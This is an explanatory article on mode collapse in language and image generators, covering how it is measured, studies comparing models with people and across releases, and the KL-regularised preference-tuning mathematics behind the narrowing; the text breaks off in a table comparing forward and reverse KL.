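# Mode collapse in text and image generators: why tuned models settle on one style, and whether product companies can fix it

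## What does it mean for a generator to collapse onto one style?

A generative model, or generator, is a program that learns from a large stock of examples to make new text or images. Mode collapse occurs when a generator concentrates on a few outputs or styles, although many others would be equally acceptable. Chatbot users notice repeated jokes and the same hushed cadence in every poem, while people who use image generators get a glossy look whatever they ask for. The individual outputs are often good, and frequently better than those of an older, more varied model. A company can therefore improve its generator on every test that scores one output at a time, even as the outputs become more alike.

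### Each answer is one draw

Suppose that a hundred people each open a chatbot and type "tell me a joke about coffee", a request that serves as the running example of *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025). No finished joke sits in storage waiting for them. The large language model behind the chatbot writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole joke y in answer to a request x is the product of the steps:

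p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

So for a given request, the model defines a probability distribution over every possible answer, and each of the hundred people receives one sample from it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define generative models in general as models that are trained to fit the distribution their examples came from and that generate by sampling from the fitted distribution.

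A distribution's modes are its peaks, and in a collapsed generator one or two of them hold nearly all the probability. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, express this as a collision probability, the chance that two independent draws for the same request match. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. If a model has a hundred coffee jokes, all equally likely, two people get the same joke 1% of the time. If one joke has 90% of the probability and ten others have 1% each, they get the same joke about 81% of the time (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²). Dividing one by the collision probability gives the effective number of jokes, which is 100 for the first model and about 1.2 for the second, even though the second can produce eleven.

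A high collision probability is not a fault in itself. A hundred people who ask for the capital of France should all get the same answer. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare the model with a target, such as the spread of answers that people gave to a survey question. They call it mode collapse only when the model's answers match each other more often than the target's do. They also found cases where a model's answers were too varied. Coffee jokes have no agreed target, which is one reason researchers can look at the same repetitions and disagree about how serious they are.

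Collapse also concerns a model's output, which can differ a good deal from what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on requests that called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one.

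### How training shapes the distribution

Training determines in stages which jokes a model is likely to tell. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the version produced by each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes these stages.

Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, about six trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The resulting base model will continue any kind of text, so its output is varied, but it is hard to use. Given the words "tell me a joke about coffee", it may produce a good joke, a bad one, a forum argument about espresso or three more requests for jokes, because the web contains all of these.

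Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair requests with the kind of answer they want and train the model to imitate those answers. The model picks up the style of whoever wrote them. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, two other language models produced the roughly 2.3 million examples.

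The next step, preference tuning, starts with a person or a judge model comparing two answers to the same request and picking one. In the classic method, developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the picked answers above the rejected ones. The reward model's score for an answer estimates how well raters would like it. During reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty discourages the generator from drifting too far from a reference model, which is usually the generator as it was before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the Olmo 3 recipe, trains the generator directly on the pairs of picked and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

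Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as sums or code that must pass tests. For Olmo 3 Think, this round used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to a real picture a little at a time until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse that process in small steps, using the picture's caption as a guide. To make a new portrait, the software starts from fresh noise, and the model removes it step by step until there is a face. Different starting noise gives a different portrait, so here too each image is one draw from a distribution, and the words "a portrait" only determine which distribution. A badly collapsed model turns a hundred different samples of noise into portraits with much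 the same face and lighting.

Image generators are trained in a similar order to text generators. Developers pretrain on a vast collection of captioned pictures, commonly fine-tune on a much smaller set selected for its looks, and may then tune on people's choices between pairs of images.

### Where the name comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on an earlier kind of image generator and was in use years before ChatGPT appeared. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train an image generator using two competing networks. One turns random noise into images, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the first network. The paper also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long while the discriminator stays fixed can turn too many different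 noise inputs into the same image.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses both that name and "mode collapse". *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains the second name by noting that the training data have many modes and the generator outputs samples from only a few. In a toy example that both works reproduce, the generator produces samples from one mode until the discriminator learns to reject them, then switches to another, and never covers them all. Goodfellow thought complete collapse was rare and partial collapse common. His examples of partial collapse were batches of images with the same colour or texture themes, or several views of the same dog. These are close to what users of today's image generators complain about.

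Language researchers borrowed the term some years later. Zhang and colleagues credit a 2022 piece by the pseudonymous writer Janus, among others. By 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treated the reduced variety of tuned models as well known from anecdotes but still in need of measurement. The term's meaning also changed. In an adversarial network, collapse meant that training had failed, because the generator did not reproduce the training data as it was supposed to. A tuned chatbot may narrow even when training goes as its developers planned and scores rise throughout, and the narrowing is visible only in comparison with an outside standard, such as the base model or a group of human writers.

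Mode collapse is often confused with "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Model collapse is a decay across generations of models when each one trains on the output of the last. Rare material disappears first, and later the whole distribution shrinks and drifts away from the original. They fine-tuned a small language model repeatedly on its predecessors' text and saw its performance fall, though only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data in the training set.

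Researchers dispute how much of a threat this poses. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse". They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic set-ups, often ones in which developers discard all earlier data after every round.

Mode collapse can happen to one model in a single course of training, without such a chain. But the two processes can reinforce each other. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a simple image model trained on handwritten digits lost variety in its first generation, and reusing its output as training data made the loss worse. Something similar may happen outside experiments. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, argues that training data now contains so much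 ChatGPT text that other companies' models pick up its habits without any preference tuning of their own.

### Three kinds of narrowing

"The outputs all look alike" can describe quite different situations, and a generator may suffer from one without the others.

The simplest form of collapse is low within-prompt diversity, where a model keeps giving the same answer to the same request. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from the early ChatGPT by asking for a joke in ten different wordings, always in a new conversation. Over 90% were the same 25 jokes. One about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times, and one about scientists who don't trust atoms, because they make up everything, appeared 119 times. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers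 from a conventionally fine-tuned model to "Tell me a funny joke". Three are the same atoms joke, and four are about a chicken going to a séance.

In another kind of collapse, the style stays the same even when the requests change. Every generator has a default style, the look or voice it produces when the request specifies none, and that style can appear in everything it makes. All but one of Jentzsch and Kersting's 1,008 jokes were in question-and-answer form. When they asked for jokes about cats or machine learning, the subjects changed but the jokes followed the same pattern, such as one asking why the machine learning algorithm crossed the road.

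The same habit appears at a much larger scale in poetry. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, opened one poem in six with "in twilight's hush". Poems can share these words and still all be different, so a test that looks only for repeated answers to one request could miss a very strong house style.

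Different models can also give similar answers to the same request, which is between-model similarity. Matthews and Hamilton print two haiku about incarceration, one from an Olmo model and one from a much smaller Llama model made by Meta. The first opens with "Cold stone walls confine" and the second with "Cold steel walls confine". Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of similarity to prominence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river.

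Researchers disagree about how alike the models' outputs are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river again dominated, but the models produced many rarer comparisons too. The paper points out that nobody had collected answers from people, who might also choose the river. Models differ in what they overuse. Matthews and Hamilton found that Google's Gemma models used "plea" in a quarter to a half of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

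A model that repeats itself may or may not repeat what other models produce, and the difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. If one model always produces the scarecrow joke and another always produces the atoms joke, each has collapsed completely, but a user who alternates between them still gets two jokes instead of one. Switching models adds no variety if both always produce the scarecrow joke.

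### Why one output gives nothing away

Someone who asks for a single coffee joke can't easily tell the model with a hundred equally likely jokes from the one that returns the same favourite nine times in ten. The favourite may well be among the first model's hundred, and it may be funnier than the joke the first model returns. Spread is a property of the whole distribution, so a single draw carries almost no information about it. If a hundred people each ask the second model once, about ninety will get the same joke, but none of them can tell that from their own result. Matthews and Hamilton make this point about users generally, saying that what looks original to each of them turns out to be repetitive in bulk.

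Automatic quality checks also miss this loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which the reward rises and each output scores well while the range of outputs shrinks. A reward model that grades outputs one at a time will keep giving a good joke a high score, even if the generator repeats it a hundred times.

A few draws are enough to detect repetition on a single request, since two draws would match 1% of the time from the varied model and 81% of the time from the collapsed one. But ordinary users seldom take those draws. Someone who wants a second joke asks for "another" in the same conversation, where the first joke is now part of the text the model continues from, and that changes the distribution. A house style becomes visible only over many different requests, so the people who notice it tend to be regular users who remember earlier outputs.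 Branwen's page cites the labels they have coined, "ChatGPTese" and "the Midjourney look". Users can notice that different models resemble each other only if they use more than one.

Companies that run generators can look at outputs in bulk, but they differ in what they can change. A lab trains general-purpose models and offers them to others, and it can alter any stage of training. An application company sells a product for a particular use, such as drafting advertisements or illustrating children's books, built on its own or other companies' models. Some companies do both, such as OpenAI, which sells developers access to its models and also sells ChatGPT to the public. An application company that rents a model gets one whose output distribution someone else has already shaped. It can reword the prompt, generate several outputs and choose among them, or train the model further if the lab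 permits it or the model is openly available.

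## How much have generators narrowed, and how is it measured?

Much of the early evidence for narrowing came from people who knew an older system well and found something missing from its replacement. One of them made a few hundred images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (2022) and Midjourney v6, a later and more polished generator. DALL-E 2 often produced surprising colours and contrasts, tended to show a single subject, and could turn a vague prompt into many different scenes. Midjourney filled the whole frame with detail, used more uniform colours and followed prompts literally. The same user saw these habits in DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Google's Imagen models. When given example pictures to imitate, Midjourney matched their style but still added intricate detail and realistic human silhouettes.

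This impression came from heavy use, without a controlled test. The systems differ in training data and also in design, since DALL-E 2 removes noise from the pixels directly while the later ones work on a compressed version of the picture. The user mostly blamed tuning to people's preferences, but comparing finished products can't separate these causes.

Janus's 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* documented something similar in text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers before ChatGPT. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave each token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The original davinci, an older model without this tuning, spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

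Janus also tried raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text stayed close to the usual answer for a short while before turning into nonsense. When Janus edited the middle of an answer about bugs, the model often continued in a way that fitted the edit but still came back to the same conclusion, that everyone must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. Janus called these endings attractors.

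The post's first title blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a generator against a reward model. Janus changed the title and added a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. In 2023 another group tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and on the base model behind both versions. The RLHF model did not show the fixation on 97. Across a handful of prompts, the group found that the base model did not consistently have the widest spread.

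The 2023 test was small, and it looked only at how a model spread its probability over a single number. One reader disagreed, partly about what to measure, arguing that a model may have many ways to word each line of a poem and still write the same kind of poem every time. After a few hours of asking for Japanese verse, this reader had found text-davinci-003 far more limited than text-davinci-002.

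### Putting a number on sameness

To compare thousands of outputs, researchers usually start with an embedding model, a network that converts a text or picture into a long list of numbers. The list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and outputs with similar content have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. The average similarity over all pairs of answers to one request is a simple measure of within-prompt diversity, and a higher average means less variety.

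Very different sets of answers can have the same average, though. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an average of 0.8 could come from a pool of mild rewordings, or from one dominant idea and a minority of quite different ones.

The Vendi score, which dates from 2023, uses the whole pattern of similarities. For n images, the calculation starts from an n-by-n matrix that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1s on the diagonal because each image is identical to itself. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

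Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result behaves like a count of distinct images, as a set of four shows.

| Four images | Eigenvalues after dividing by 4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Every pair 0.9 similar | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | about 1.42 |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Every pair 0.7 similar | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | about 2.18 |
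| Nothing in common | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

When every pair of the four images has a similarity of 0.9, the matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 and three of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing each by four gives one value of 0.925 and three of 0.025. The entropy is −0.925 × ln 0.925 − 3 × 0.025 × ln 0.025, or about 0.349. The exponential of that is about 1.42, so the four near-copies count as about 1.42 images.

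The effective number of jokes in the previous section came from squared probabilities, which give rare answers less weight than the entropy formula does. The collapsed model had about 1.2 effective jokes by squared probabilities and would have about 1.7 by entropy. Published "effective numbers" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

A Vendi score also depends on which image features the embedding model captures, so the choice of embedding can change which generator looks best. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, found that Stable Diffusion XL did badly on realism and diversity together when measured with features sensitive to fine detail. With features that track content more closely, it was among the best models for realism. They suspect that its smooth, slightly soft pictures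 explain the difference.

A single diversity score also doesn't show what varies. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared Vendi scores with separate measures of variety within a set of images, covering the main object, the background, the apparent wealth of the setting and its state of repair. For the image model FLUX.1, the Vendi score had a correlation of 0.59 with variety in the object but only 0.03 with variety in the background. A set of images showing differently shaped teapots on the same table could therefore score well.

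A house style is especially hard to measure because it repeats across requests. If researchers pool images from many prompts, differences between the prompts raise the diversity score even if the generator has a fixed look. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that the Vendi scores of users' images mostly rose between October 2023 and February 2024. It also found that images tended to be more varied when prompts were richer and less repetitive, so changes in users' prompts may explain the rise.

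One remedy is to score each prompt separately. *LatentCRF* (2024) did this for 1,632 image descriptions and averaged the results. *Scendi Score* (2024) instead tries to separate the variety in the prompts from the variety the generator adds. But a per-prompt score still misses a house style. A hundred different dogs and a hundred different kitchens could score well even if they all had the same golden light and glossy surfaces. To measure that, someone has to compare the dogs with the kitchens, using a tool that responds to style and ignores the subject.

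### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known measurement of narrowing in text comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, and relies on embedding similarity. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Earlier studies had often used artificial tasks, such as asking for random names, but Jiang and colleagues wanted requests that people really make. They took 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used another OpenAI model to identify the 26,070 that allowed more than one good answer. Of these open-ended requests, about 58% asked for creative content and 15% for help with brainstorming.

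For the main experiment, the researchers picked 100 requests that people had checked were open-ended, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They covered more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. The temperature was 1.0 and top-p was 0.9. This top-p setting limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. It is a common choice, but it removes some rare answers by itself.

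Each model gave very similar answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8, whereas answers to randomly paired requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a different sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar. Average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the highest score was between the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from different companies also shared whole phrases, as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

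Another test took the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to one request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 might have come from one model if each model had its own way of answering, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. Eight is therefore some way short of complete mixing, but nobody has established what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

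The paper's most famous example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Plots of this kind discard a lot of information. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They also had a language model read each answer and note what it compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from the original project, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, so there was one dominant idea and no real second group.

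That correction makes the answers look more concentrated in one respect, and the rarer metaphors are weaker evidence of variety than they first appear. In Schaeffer and colleagues' set of 750 answers, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2 by the entropy formula. But 132 of those answers, mostly from five of the fifteen models, were lists of several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the results for it overstate how narrow the models' metaphors are in general.

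Their more serious objection is that answers to the same request score as similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a length and a tone. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. With a baseline similarity of 0.7, four answers with four different ideas would have a Vendi score of about 2.2, as the table above shows.

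The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for the scale, which concedes part of the point. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to collect human answers from paid online workers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they left them out.

### Whether automatic judges can recognise equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether the models that score answers during training give similar scores to equally good answers. They collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to 50 of the requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. The other 12,500 judgements were choices between two answers, with 25 people judging each pair. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes were split almost evenly.

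The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. All three measures agreed less with people when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them.

Part of that drop would occur with any scoring method. When a test removes the very good and very bad answers, the rest have similar average human ratings, so correlations fall even if the scorer is no worse. The result still matters for training, because if a reward model scores two coffee jokes 0.6 and 0.8 when raters like them equally, reinforcement learning will push the generator towards the second.

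### How models compare with people

One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to autumn 2026 releases such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, ignoring differences in spelling and plurals.

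Oak made up 95% of the trees that models named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When models were asked to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Most models that avoided the favourite chose the same second option. For instance, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh left out the instruction to use one word, so the short format didn't create the pattern.

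Psychologists have long asked people to list members of everyday categories, so Parikh could compare the models' answers with people's first answers in 20 of the categories. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses, while people's most common answer made up 36% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, only 31% of people said oak first. For fruit, 14% of people said orange first, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

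Each person gave one answer but each model gave eight, so Parikh also compared them using one vote per model, in the 14 categories with complete human data. By this count, the effective number of answers per category was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The human data come from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader group would probably vary more. People were clearly more uniform than the models only when naming countries, because two-thirds of them named their own. Naming a tree is also very different from writing a story. Still, the gap between people and models is large, and it provides the human comparison that was missing for the time metaphors. For one-word choices, at least, the models' sameness does not simply reflect human habits.

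### What image generators produce without clear instructions

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examined Midjourney and found that vague prompts with words it doesn't recognise may return "default images", stock motifs with little connection to the request. Default images are more specific than a default style because the subject itself repeats. The study found them in response to real users' everyday prompts, and found that they may leave users less satisfied.

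A default image shows what Midjourney produces when the prompt contains little usable information. It is much weaker evidence of how varied Midjourney's images are when the prompt is one it can interpret, or of whether tuning caused the default. Midjourney has not released an untuned version, so outsiders can't check whether the same motifs appeared before any preference tuning.

A study in the journal *Patterns* linked two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made an image from a text prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a caption that became the next prompt. The resulting chains of images ended in just 12 motifs.

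The loop itself may account for much of this result, which therefore may not show which subjects Stable Diffusion XL produces most often in ordinary use. Each caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the image model fills the gaps with something likely, so small tendencies add up over many passes. If each pass had a 5% chance of turning an unusual scene into a stock one, and no chain ever returned, 92% of the chains would have reached a stock scene after 50 passes. A user who made a single image would hardly notice the tendency. The captioning model may also contribute by describing odd pictures in ordinary terms. Running the same loop with an untuned image model would help to show how much of the effect comes from tuning.

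### Whether newer releases are narrower

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of text models over time, covering 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The researchers gave the models 100 everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They grouped the models by release date and measured the average cosine distance between models from different companies within each group. On the creativity test, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

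Patel and colleagues found a decline in all 1,000 random selections of models they tried. But they took one answer per request from each model, so their results measure similarity between models, not how much any single model repeats itself. Embeddings also respond to length and layout as well as to ideas. In a pilot test, Parikh found that an embedding measure had rated one Chinese model the most original in the group because of its wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, the same model was fairly ordinary. If companies' models have come to lay out lists of ideas in the same way, some of the decline that Patel and colleagues found may reflect layout.

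Parikh's one-word test is less exposed to that problem and follows individual product lines. It scores a model in bits, based on how rare its answers are among all the other models' answers. A model scores 1 if the others typically give its answers half the time, and each additional bit means the answers are half as common. Lower scores mean greater conformity.

| Product line | Earlier release | Later releases |
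|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 models: 1.20 to 1.57 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00; Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | v3-0324: 1.61 | v3.2: 3.23; v4-pro: 1.81 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist. So did Claude until Opus 4.5, which has the lowest score of all 105 models. Some of Claude's 2026 releases then moved away from the common answers, while others stayed near the bottom. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell. These comparisons mix large models with small, cheap ones, as the Gemini row shows. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the overall downward trend became too weak to distinguish from chance, although it remained within GPT, Grok, Gemini's Flash models and Qwen's largest models.

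The two DeepSeek releases are especially useful to compare because they share a base model. With the same settings, v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Evidently, a company can make a later release more varied through training after pretraining. Much of v3.2's variety disappeared when Parikh set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. The later release therefore differed less in its most likely answers than in how often it gave other ones.

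Repetition within models seems to have persisted. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how similar each model's own answers were for their 15 newer models, some of them from 2026. The average similarity was 0.805, in line with the original result, though they used different requests, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison.

For images, Astolfi and colleagues come closest to comparing successive releases. They generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo, a faster version of XL. Version 1.5 could produce the most varied pictures for a given caption, while XL scored highest for following captions and for realism. XL-Turbo's pictures were much less varied than XL's and no more realistic. For a caption about a dog holding a frisbee, the range of colours and backgrounds shrank as picture quality rose.

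Raising the guidance scale, a setting that users can change, makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces their variety. A test that used only each version's default settings could therefore mistake a higher guidance scale for a narrower model. Astolfi and colleagues tried many values for such settings and compared the best trade-offs each version could reach, so different defaults alone don't explain their result.

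Newer open models seem to continue the pattern. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition software on pictures from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested it on real photographs. If a generator draws only one kind of teapot, software trained on its pictures should fail to recognize other kinds. When prompts only named the object, software trained on pictures from newer generators did worse.

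In a follow-up test on locating objects, software trained on real photographs scored 20.2 out of 100. Software trained on generated pictures scored 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 with 2024's Flux-dev, and 3.1 with 2025's Qwen-Image. Fine textures in the newer pictures also differ from those in photographs, so lost variety explains only part of the drop. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety separately by checking how many real photographs had a generated picture close to them. Many of the poorly performing models produced pictures clustered in a small part of the range that real photographs cover.

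Detailed captions recovered much of the missing range, so these models can produce more variety than they do by default. Similarly, *DIMCIM* (2025) found that as image models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters (the values set during training), they became better at producing variations on request, but their output varied less by default.

There is little evidence about successive releases of a single commercial image product. Astolfi and colleagues and Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested only open models, partly because large tests of closed ones are expensive or impossible. The study of default images does compare Midjourney versions, but it describes a change in the kind of images they default to. Early versions defaulted to balloons, butterflies, fish and floating islands, while some of version 5's defaults were closer to surrealism and grotesque cartoons. A user who liked the floating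 islands might experience that change as a loss even if the overall range had stayed the same.

Settling the matter would require sending the same prompts to every version many times and keeping the results. This gets harder with time because companies withdraw old models. Providers retired two of the fifteen language models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study before the researchers finished their checks.

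## Why does tuning to preferences concentrate a model's outputs?

Training after pretraining can considerably change how varied a model's outputs are, as the two DeepSeek releases showed. Preference tuning is the part of that training with the clearest mathematics. Its usual objective has an exact solution that gives how often a perfectly tuned model would produce each output. Real training only approximates that solution, but the solution alone accounts for much of the narrowing.

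### A small preference becomes a large majority

During preference tuning, developers adjust the model's distribution over answers, written π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model π has moved from the reference by averaging ln(π / π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers. An answer the tuned model gives twice as often as the reference did counts as ln 2, or about 0.69, in that average. The coefficient β sets how strongly movement away from the reference is penalized.

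To find the best distribution, imagine shifting a little probability from one answer to another. The shift helps if the second answer has the higher value of r − β ln(π / π_ref), which is its reward minus a charge for how much more common it has become. That charge rises as the answer gains probability. Shifting stops paying once every answer has the same value, and this condition gives the optimum:

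π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one still has to scale the results until they add up to 1. The scaling cancels in a comparison of two answers:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

Suppose the reference model produces two styles of coffee joke, puns and dry one-liners, equally often, and puns score 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the score gap divided by β is 4, and exp(4) is about 55, so the perfectly tuned model produces about 55 puns for every one-liner.

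A gap of 0.2 is slight. Reward models commonly learn from pairwise choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the pun. The gap may even be entirely due to error in the reward model. The table shows how such a gap affects the optimum at different values of β.

| β | Odds of a pun | Puns as a share of all jokes |
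|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

The model's output matches the raters' split only at β = 1. Even then, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the reference model must give both answers equally often.

The penalty is weak at β = 0.05. Switching completely from an even mix to only puns adds a penalty of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, but raises the average reward by 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by more than 10⁴³. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has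 the same effect as halving β.

The designers of DPO derived it from the same optimum, so these calculations apply to it as well.

### Forward and reverse KL

A popular explanation of mode collapse starts from the fact that the KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap places. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, as the penalty above does, while forward KL averages over the outputs of the distribution that the model is supposed to match. Supervised fine-tuning, which can also reduce variety, minimises a forward KL towards its examples.

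In the usual account, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, forward KL penalises a model wherever the target has probability and the model does not. This encourages "mode covering", in which the model spreads itself over all the target's peaks. Reverse KL penalises a model only where it places probability itself. This encourages "mode seeking", in which the model settles on one peak and ignores the rest. The difference is easy to see with a target of half puns and half one-liners:

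| The model's puns and one-liners | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
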